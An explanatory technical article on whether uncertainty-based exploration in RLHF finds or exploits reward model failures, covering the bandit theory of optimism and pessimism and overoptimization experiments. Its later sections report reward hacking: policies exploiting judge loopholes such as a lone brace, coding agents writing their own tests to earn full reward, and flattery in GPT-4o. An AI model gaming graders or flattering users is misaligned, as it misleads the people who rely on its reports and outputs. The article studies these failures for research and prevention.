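# Does Uncertainty-Seeking Exploration Find or Exploit Reward Model Failures?

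## What is a reward model failure, and what counts as finding or exploiting one?

A reward model is a neural network that scores another AI system's outputs, so that the system can train on those scores without a person judging every output. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT and still used for most chat assistants. Because developers fit the reward model to a limited sample of human judgments, it can only approximate what people prefer, and it gives high scores to some outputs that people would dislike.

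Reinforcement learning has long used exploration methods, which steer a system towards outputs whose value is still uncertain because trying them yields information. When a learned reward model scores the outputs, the uncertain ones tend to be those for which it had little data, and these are where its scores are most likely to be wrong. Depending on the details of the set-up, exploration might therefore lead the system to exploit the reward model's errors, or it might expose them to someone who can correct them.

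### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the task's own score. While the agent acted and adjusted its behaviour to raise its predicted reward, a person compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to all the comparisons so far. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

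With language models, the work usually goes in stages, which Lambert (2025) describes at textbook length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start from a model that already follows instructions. They treat it as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and keep a copy as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They sample two answers to a prompt and ask a labeller, which can be a person or a trusted model, which answer is better. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. A survey with the same title (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset, in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma, while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that this might have changed. The user preferred the second answer.

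The choices then have to become scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that a labeller prefers one answer depends on the gap between the two scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict that labellers will pick each answer half the time. A gap of 1 predicts that they will pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, because $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and a gap of 3 predicts about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the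 rejected one. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer higher and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer higher.

The formula uses only the differences between answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself, and an answer can be overrated only relative to other answers to the same prompt. The formula also predicts that labellers will almost always choose the higher-scored answer when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed a 10% chance that a labeller responds at random, which caps the predicted probability of that choice at 95%.

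In the last stage the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. Developers restrain it with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

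where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the new one favours answers that the old one hardly ever gave. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so we can calculate the effect of a single wrong score. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the odds of that answer against any correctly scored answer are 2.7 times too high when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times too high when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs move toward this solution without reaching it.

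### What a failure is

Researchers cannot directly observe how good an answer is, so they compare two scores. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the gold reward is a more trusted score from people or from a larger model that simulates them. A reward model failure here means an output that the reward model overrates, such as a long, confident but wrong answer with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. The gold reward can also be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a reward model fitted to such labels will reproduce the mistake.

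A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail on the answers that matter in training. Liu and colleagues point out that the relevant error is the error on the answers training selects, and training selects the highest-scoring answers, where overestimates collect. As the policy changes, it also produces answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data, so good accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak guarantee of accuracy on those answers.

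Reward hacking means earning a high score through such a flaw. Lambert's examples include repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score. He traces flattery partly to preference data that puts too much weight on being supportive. In April 2025, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed a user's statement that they felt like both a god and a prophet.

Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a clear case from Atari. Researchers froze a finished reward model, giving it no further labels, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does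 worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at the task the reward model defines, but that task no longer matches the one people wanted done.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more labels can reduce it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models trained independently on the same dataset with the same settings. The models gave different scores to the same answer because the data did not determine what it was worth. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or real disagreement among labellers, and more labels can't remove it. For example, one reader may reasonably like a detailed answer that another reasonably finds wordy.

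The usual tool for telling them apart is an ensemble, several reward models with different random seeds or different samples of the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing such methods, gives the standard decomposition. With $Y$ the label, $X$ the pair of answers and $\theta$ the parameters of one ensemble member,

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X;\theta]\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X;\theta]\big]$$

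The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If both members of a two-model ensemble predict that labellers will split evenly on a pair of answers, the total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If one member predicts 95% for the first answer and the other predicts 5%, the average prediction and total variance are the same, but about 0.20 of the variance is epistemic. Asking a few labellers would give the first ensemble almost no new information, but it would show that at least one member of the second is badly wrong. A method that uses only the average prediction cannot distinguish these cases, so it will use some of its labels on pairs where labellers differ in taste.

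### Finding and exploiting

A failure is *found* when an output that the reward model overrates is generated and then judged by something more reliable than the reward model. A failure is *exploited* when training makes the policy more likely to produce that output. The same failure can be both found and exploited, because finding depends on who judges the output and exploiting depends on how the policy changes.

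A policy might give a flattering, false answer once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model might score it very highly. If the reward model is frozen and nobody examines the answer, repeated updates make it more common, so training exploits the failure without anyone finding it. A tester who instead searches for high-scoring answers and shows this one to a labeller, without updating the policy, has found the failure but not exploited it.

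Under online training, where labellers keep judging the policy's current answers, the same output can both exploit a reward model failure and lead labellers to find it, and exploitation will often come first. Labellers who read 2,000 sampled answers have less than one chance in five of seeing the flattering one. Once training has made it a hundred times as frequent, a sample of the same size will contain about twenty copies. Some exploitation may therefore have to happen before labellers find the failure, at least when they see only what the policy happens to produce.

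Leike and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018. They argued that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models because no new feedback corrects the loopholes the agents discover, whereas online feedback lets users notice the attempts and respond. Christiano and colleagues had already reported that collecting feedback during training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Leike's group also suggested training agents specifically to find such weaknesses and passing the cases to the user for review, which would separate the search from the policy that people eventually use. Neither definition covers repair, but finding a failure helps only if training on the new label changes the reward model's scores for both that output and similar ones.

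### Three places where uncertainty can enter

Researchers can use an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to choose queries, the outputs or pairs of outputs sent to a labeller. Christiano and colleagues drew a large number of clip pairs, had each member of an ensemble predict the preferred clip, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. A query rule like this can help find failures, but because it doesn't change the policy's reward, it gives the policy no additional reason to produce uncertain outputs.

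A method can also use the uncertainty estimate as an exploration bonus in the policy's reward. This approach is called optimism because it treats uncertain responses as better than their estimated rewards, so that the policy tries them. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes one common type of bonus as overestimating highly uncertain rewards, which gives the policy an incentive to explore uncertain responses. However, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonus formulations can fail to be optimistic.

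Pessimism reverses the sign and uses the uncertainty estimate as a penalty, so that the policy avoids uncertain outputs. In the simplest version, the policy trains on $r - \lambda s$, where $r$ is the estimated reward, $s$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ is the degree of caution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts the reward for both kinds of uncertainty, measuring one by disagreement within an ensemble and the other by disagreement among annotators.

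Bonus and penalty are close to mirror images. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores and derive the reward that should stand in its place. When the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the answer is $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ for the optimist and $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$ for the pessimist, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient from the training objective. With $\beta = 0.5$, two invented answers compare as follows:

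| | Mean score | Variance | Reward with bonus | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Unusual answer | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, training on the mean alone ends with odds of 2.7 to 1 for the familiar answer. The penalty raises those odds to about 16 to 1. The bonus reverses them to 2.2 to 1 for the unusual answer. A query rule might send the pair to a labeller and leave the odds at 2.7 to 1 until the labeller has judged it.

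Much of the apparent disagreement about uncertainty in RLHF comes from confusing these uses and their settings. Some papers recommend seeking uncertain outputs and others recommend avoiding them, and both can be right. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in one training objective. It fits the reward model to the comparisons and adds a term for the value that the best possible policy would reach under that model. The term has a plus sign when labellers supply new comparisons during training and a minus sign when the dataset is fixed. Among reward models that fit the data about equally well, the online version favours those that give the best policy a higher value, and the offline version favours those that give it a lower one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also argues for pessimism only in the offline setting,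 and notes that online collection lets the agent influence which data it gets. So if an uncertainty penalty reduces overoptimization against a frozen reward model, that isn't evidence against an uncertainty bonus when labellers judge the results. The success of uncertainty-based queries isn't evidence for the bonus either.

All three uses rely on the uncertainty estimate being high where the reward model is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* lists as an assumption that uncertainty bounds the size of the error. *RewardUQ* counts the comparisons that violate this assumption, in which the plausible ranges of the two scores do not overlap but the order is still wrong. A query rule skips these confident errors, and a penalty barely lowers their scores. A bonus adds nothing to them, but ordinary training can exploit the inflated scores without one.

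## Why should optimism correct its own mistakes, and when does it not?

The case for optimism comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. The name refers to a row of slot machines. In each round the learner plays one machine and sees only that machine's payoff. A machine that looks poor after a few unlucky plays may still be the best, and only further plays can show it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats RLHF as a bandit of this kind, with the prompt as the situation and each possible answer as a machine.

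An optimistic learner plays the option with the highest sum of estimated payoff and exploration bonus. The learner gains if the option is good. If it is bad, the payoff lowers the estimate, the extra observation shrinks the bonus, and the learner soon switches to another option. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) justifies adding the two numbers by noting that a sum can be high because the option has paid well so far or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a good reason to play it.

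### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The best-known optimistic rule is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. Suppose the learner has tried option $a$ a total of $N(a)$ times, with an average payoff of $\bar r(a)$. It then plays the option with the highest value of

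$$\bar r(a) + b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(T^2/\delta)}{N(a)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure. The formula assumes that true average payoffs $r(a)$ lie between 0 and 1 and that single payoffs vary around them with a standard deviation of 1. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bonus $b(a)$ is 6.4 after one try, 0.64 after a hundred and 0.064 after ten thousand. An untried option has an infinite bonus, so the learner starts by playing everything once.

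The size of the bonus comes from a standard result on averages of noisy data: the true value $r(a)$ almost always lies within $b(a)$ of the estimate. Suppose that it does so for every option. If $a^*$ is the best option and $a$ is the one the learner chose, then

$$r(a^*) \;\le\; \bar r(a^*) + b(a^*) \;\le\; \bar r(a) + b(a) \;\le\; r(a) + 2b(a)$$

The outer steps use the intervals around the two estimates, and the middle step holds because the learner chose the option with the highest total. So the chosen option can be worse than the best one by at most $2b(a)$, twice its bonus. The learner can make a large mistake only on an option with a large bonus, and each such mistake shrinks that bonus.

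This limits how often the learner can repeat a mistake. If an option is worse than the best by a gap $\Delta$, the learner will choose it only while $2b(a) \ge \Delta$, which allows about $8\log(T^2/\delta)/\Delta^2$ tries. With 10,000 rounds, $\delta = 0.1$ and a gap of 0.5, that is about 660 tries. The *regret* is the total shortfall over all rounds compared with always playing the best option. Chen and colleagues prove that with $A$ options the expected regret of UCB is at most $8\sqrt{AT\log(T^2/\delta)}$. This bound grows roughly as the square root of $T$, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm has a better worst case.

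*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the same argument covers a family of optimistic algorithms. Once the confidence interval around a bad option is narrower than the gap between that option's expected reward and the best option's, the learner can choose it again only if some interval is wrong. The rest of the proof is arithmetic, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the intervals and the quality of the data behind them.

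### What the argument assumes

For optimism to correct its mistakes, the learner must see the true payoff of what it chose, at least on average. A frozen reward model cannot supply this. When it scores a policy's answer, it returns the estimate the learner already had, so neither $b(a)$ nor the bound $2b(a)$ shrinks. Random noise in the labels averages out, but if labellers have a steady bias, more labels only narrow the interval around a wrong value.

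A flawed scorer can still be useful if the algorithm using it keeps observing true payoffs. One of Krishnamurthy's examples is an algorithm that combines online payoffs with biased predictions from a machine learning model trained on other data. The algorithm corrects for the bias, and because the predictions correlate with the true payoffs, it needs fewer tries to rule out a bad option.

The intervals must also be valid. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) requires that, with high probability, every option's true value lies inside its interval in every round. If the interval for a bad option is too high, the learner tries the option and the payoff corrects the estimate. But if the interval for the best option is too low, the learner may never try it again, so no payoff corrects the estimate. Under optimism with accurate feedback, the errors that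 last longest therefore tend to be confident underestimates.

Finally, the truth must be among the possibilities that the learner considers. This is automatic in a row of slot machines, where each machine has its own average. But a language model rarely gives the same long answer twice, so a reward model has to generalise from the answers that labellers have judged to those they haven't. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes an optimistic learner as one that considers all the environments consistent with its data and acts as if the most favourable one were real. If the real environment was never among them, more data only narrows the set to other, false environments.

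Krishnamurthy discusses this problem for linear bandits, in which the learner predicts payoffs as a weighted sum of an option's features. When the true payoffs can depart from the linear formula in any way, standard algorithms have linear regret, meaning that the average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero. It is again guaranteed to shrink to zero if the departure for each option is less than half of that option's gap, which is how much worse its payoff is than the best option's. Under this condition, the model's estimate can be off by almost a full point for an option that is two points worse than the best, but it must be exactly right for the best option.

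Theorists who apply optimism to RLHF keep these assumptions. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study an algorithm that gets a new preference label in every round, refits the reward model to all labels so far, and adds a bonus. They prove that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, assuming that the set of candidate reward functions is finite and includes the true one.

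### Four options

An invented example makes the effect of labels easier to see. A learner starts with an estimate and a spread, its measure of uncertainty, for each of four answers:

| Option | Estimate | Spread | True value | Estimate plus spread | Estimate minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
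| D | 1.3 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

C and D are both reward model failures, but the learner is unsure about C and almost certain about D, so D is a confident error. Labeling an option replaces its estimate with the true value, sets its spread to zero, and changes nothing else.

The optimistic rule, estimate plus spread, first picks C, the worst option, at 1.6. The label drops C to −1.0, leaving B in the lead at 1.4, just ahead of D at 1.35. B's label raises it to 1.5, still the highest total, so the learner stays with B. The rules that use the estimate alone and the estimate minus the spread both start with D. Its label drops it to −0.5, and both rules then pick A and stay with it.

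| Rule | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate plus spread | C, then B; stays at 1.5 | stays on C at −1.0 |
| Estimate alone | D, then A; stays at 1.0 | stays on D at −0.5 |
| Estimate minus spread | D, then A; stays at 1.0 | stays on D at −0.5 |

The optimistic rule makes the same first choice with or without labels, but it ends with the best total of the three rules when it has labels and the worst when it doesn't. With labels, it recovers from its bad start by the end of the second round, when all three rules have a total of 0.5, and it leads from the third round on. Without labels, it loses half a point more than the other two rules in every round.

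The optimist never tries D. Its estimate for D is wrong by 1.8, which is 36 times the spread, but a bonus of 0.05 raises D only to 1.35, and by then the learner has found an option worth 1.5. The learner would try D only if the bonus were more than four times the spread. Ignoring D adds no regret for a learner that always plays the top option. An RLHF policy, however, spreads its probability over many answers. Suppose developers train a policy on the optimist's final estimates, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference policy that makes all four answers equally likely. By the formula for the exact solution, the trained policy will give answer D about 12% of the time.

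The other two rules find D immediately, because they try the option with the highest estimate, but they never label C. A policy trained in the same way on their final estimates gives answer C about 24% of the time. So with labels, the bonus finds the failure the learner was unsure about (C) but misses the one it was sure about (D), while ordinary reward-seeking does the reverse.

Optimism can also find failures without finding the best answer. If B's spread had been 0.1 instead of 0.6, its total would have been only 0.9. The optimist would then have tried C, D and A in that order and stayed on A. It would have found both failures but missed B, the best option, because B's estimate was too low and its spread too small.

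### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Without labels, even a learner that adds no bonus chose badly in this example. This is generally to be expected, because picking the option with the highest estimate favors options with large positive errors. The chosen estimate is therefore too high on average, even if no individual estimate is biased. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0 and the estimates are correct on average, with random errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, and with a hundred options it will be about 2.5.

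Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate this effect from ordinary uncertainty. If $\hat a$ is the option with the highest estimate, then

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; \big[r(a^*) - \bar r(a^*)\big] + \big[\bar r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)\big]$$

The first bracket is how far the estimate for the best option falls below its true value. It averages to zero because which option is best does not depend on the data. The second bracket is how far the estimate for the chosen option exceeds its true value. It would also average to zero if the learner had chosen $\hat a$ without looking at the data, but the learner chose it because its estimate was high. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the choice and the error, and point out that it can be large even if only one option has few observations.

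Collecting more data does not help if the data are about the wrong options. Chen and colleagues give an example with two options, worth 1 and 0, and a fixed dataset with one observation of the bad option and the rest of the good one. A learner that picks the option with the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large the dataset. When the dataset is very large, the average for the good option is almost exactly 1, so the learner picks the bad option whenever the single observation of it exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time.

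A bonus makes this much worse because it adds the most to options with the noisiest estimates, which are the most likely to look too good by chance. With the confidence width that Chen and colleagues use for fixed data, at $\delta = 0.05$, an option observed once has a bonus of about 3.2, while the well-observed option has a bonus close to zero. An optimistic learner would therefore pick the bad option about 99% of the time. Subtracting the width instead of adding it would reduce the error rate to about 1 in 70,000. In a live bandit, roughly ten more tries of the bad option would bring its bonus below 1 and end the mistake, but a learner with a fixed dataset can't try it again.

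### Pessimism for fixed datasets

Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee for learners that subtract the bonus instead of adding it. For a single choice, it follows in almost the same way as the one for optimism. If the learner picks the option $\hat a$ with the highest value of $\bar r(a) - b(a)$, and all the intervals are valid, then

$$r(a^*) \;\le\; \big[\bar r(a^*) - b(a^*)\big] + 2b(a^*) \;\le\; \big[\bar r(\hat a) - b(\hat a)\big] + 2b(a^*) \;\le\; r(\hat a) + 2b(a^*)$$

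The pessimist's loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the *best* option, whereas the optimist's is at most twice the uncertainty about the *chosen* option. A learner that receives labels can reduce its uncertainty about whatever it chooses, so the optimist's bound improves with more labels. A learner with a fixed dataset can't do this, but the pessimist's bound may already be small if the data include many observations of the best option.

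Earlier theory often required the dataset to cover every option or every policy reasonably well, which is rare in practice. Jin and colleagues' coverage condition requires data only along the path that the best policy would take. The people who gathered the data could have chosen actions in any way, provided that the recorded outcomes came from the real environment. For problems with a linear structure, Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better with the same data. If the data contain little information about the best policy, neither pessimism nor any other method can make up for it.

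For bandits, Chen and colleagues measure coverage with the number $C^* = 1/d(a^*)$, where $d(a^*)$ is the best option's share of the data. With $N$ observations of $A$ options, the pessimist's loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

For four options, 10,000 observations and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.30 if the best option makes up a tenth of the data. If it makes up a hundredth, the bound is 0.96, almost the whole range of possible payoffs. The number of bad options has much less effect. With 4,000 options and the best one still making up a tenth of the data, the bound rises only to 0.45.

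Zhu and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The usual way of fitting a reward model then recovers the true weights, at least in the directions that the comparisons test. But a policy that maximises the fitted reward can still fail. They construct a bandit with four answers in which this policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. They see the same failure in the overoptimization that other researchers found in experiments.

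Their pessimistic method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well. It scores each policy by its value under the least favourable function in the set, and selects the policy with the highest score. On the same four-answer problem, the loss of this policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The guarantee also holds relative to policies other than the best one, so if the comparisons cover a decent but suboptimal policy well, the selected policy will do nearly as well as that one.

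Coverage has a slightly different meaning here, because comparisons give information only about differences between answers. Zhu and colleagues describe two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second feature but not the first, which they share. An estimate of the first answer's absolute reward could therefore be arbitrarily uncertain, even though the choice between the two doesn't depend on the shared feature. So they measure each policy against a baseline, and suggest using the features that appear most often in the data. Without this baseline, a penalty for uncertainty could reject well-tested answers because of uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice.

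Zhu and colleagues note that their method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They present penalties like the KL term as a rough substitute, since these keep the policy near answers the data cover. For online learning, they suggest sending labellers the pairs of answers whose difference the existing data cover worst.

Pessimism depends on valid intervals as much as optimism does. The theorem of Jin and colleagues requires the penalty to be at least as large as the actual error, with high probability, for every option. Option D in the invented example violates this requirement. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because D has the smallest spread of the four and each increase lowers the other options' estimates more than D's. Under the same KL coefficient of 0.1, a policy trained on the initial estimates would favour D over A by 20 to 1. Subtracting one spread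 from each estimate would raise those odds to 33 to 1.

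## What happens when the scorer is never corrected?

Without labels, every rule in the four-option example stayed on a bad answer. A language model can give far more than four answers and shifts towards high scorers gradually, so it may improve for a while before the scorer's errors start making its answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long the improvement lasts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they froze each small model and optimised against it. They called the small model's score the proxy reward and the large model's score the gold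 reward.

They used two kinds of optimisation, ordinary reinforcement learning (in most runs without a KL penalty) and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so $n$ directly measures how widely it searches.

### The two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

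$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

The slope of the best-of-$n$ curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

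For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward would peak at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples per prompt, and fall back to its starting value at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

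The highest estimate tends to be too high, but that alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the proxy overstates the gain, but selecting harder still improves the answers on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the comparison data. If longer answers were always better in the data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

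Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward that optimisation could reach. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend heavily on their training settings.

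### What later work changed

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall, and has also found it in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. The main addition since then is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which offers one. The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward achievable with each proxy grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise it by only 40%.

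They also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, moving the policy further from its starting point cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization. So the distance a policy can safely move grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

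The growth is slow, but its exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues selected from or reweighted fixed samples of answers instead of training a policy, and their gold reward came from a model. They note that ensembles and other pessimistic adjustments can reduce overoptimization.

None of these experiments needed an exploration bonus to produce overoptimization. Drawing more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one was enough.

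### An exploit has to be sampled first

Developers also train language model agents against fixed programs, such as a set of tests that checks whether code works. An answer that exploits a loophole in such a program gets too high a score, like an answer that a reward model overrates. Training can reinforce either kind of answer only after the policy has produced it.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm, shows why. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and computes an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. GRPO computes no advantage for an answer it didn't sample, however highly the grader would have scored it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*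 (2026) makes the same point about traits, which can neither spread nor decline if no output displays them, even if they are correlated with reward.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with language models as judges of mathematics answers. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never produced such strings on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fit any of the 14 known patterns, and no exploit took hold in three control runs of 300 training steps. The researchers then added the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data at different rates. All three matching runs with these additions ended in exploitation.

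To predict which pattern would take hold first, the researchers calculated each pattern's "exposure" by multiplying the number of answers per step, 256, by how often the policy produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6 rewarded answers per step, while one that makes up 0.3% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of only 0.7. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate did so in only six. These results come from one small policy and from exploits that the researchers planted, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs in practice.

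A wider search makes a rare exploit easier to hit. If 1% of a policy's answers contain an exploit, 16 samples have a 15% chance of including one and 64 samples have a 47% chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports a likely consequence of this in 325 training runs on coding problems. In one of its two set-ups, the policy could write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. Taking more samples per prompt could make hacks reach half of all answers at an earlier training step. The timing also depended on the starting rate of hacking, the order of the problems, the learning rate and chance.

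Whether an exploit spreads also depends on how often the policy can earn reward honestly. In a GRPO group of eight, an exploit has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only answer rewarded. If six of the eight answers are rewarded, each has an advantage of about 0.5. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on problems that the starting policy rarely solved. On easier problems, some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 and still did not spread, because honest answers received most of the reward. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

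### Exploits in finished models

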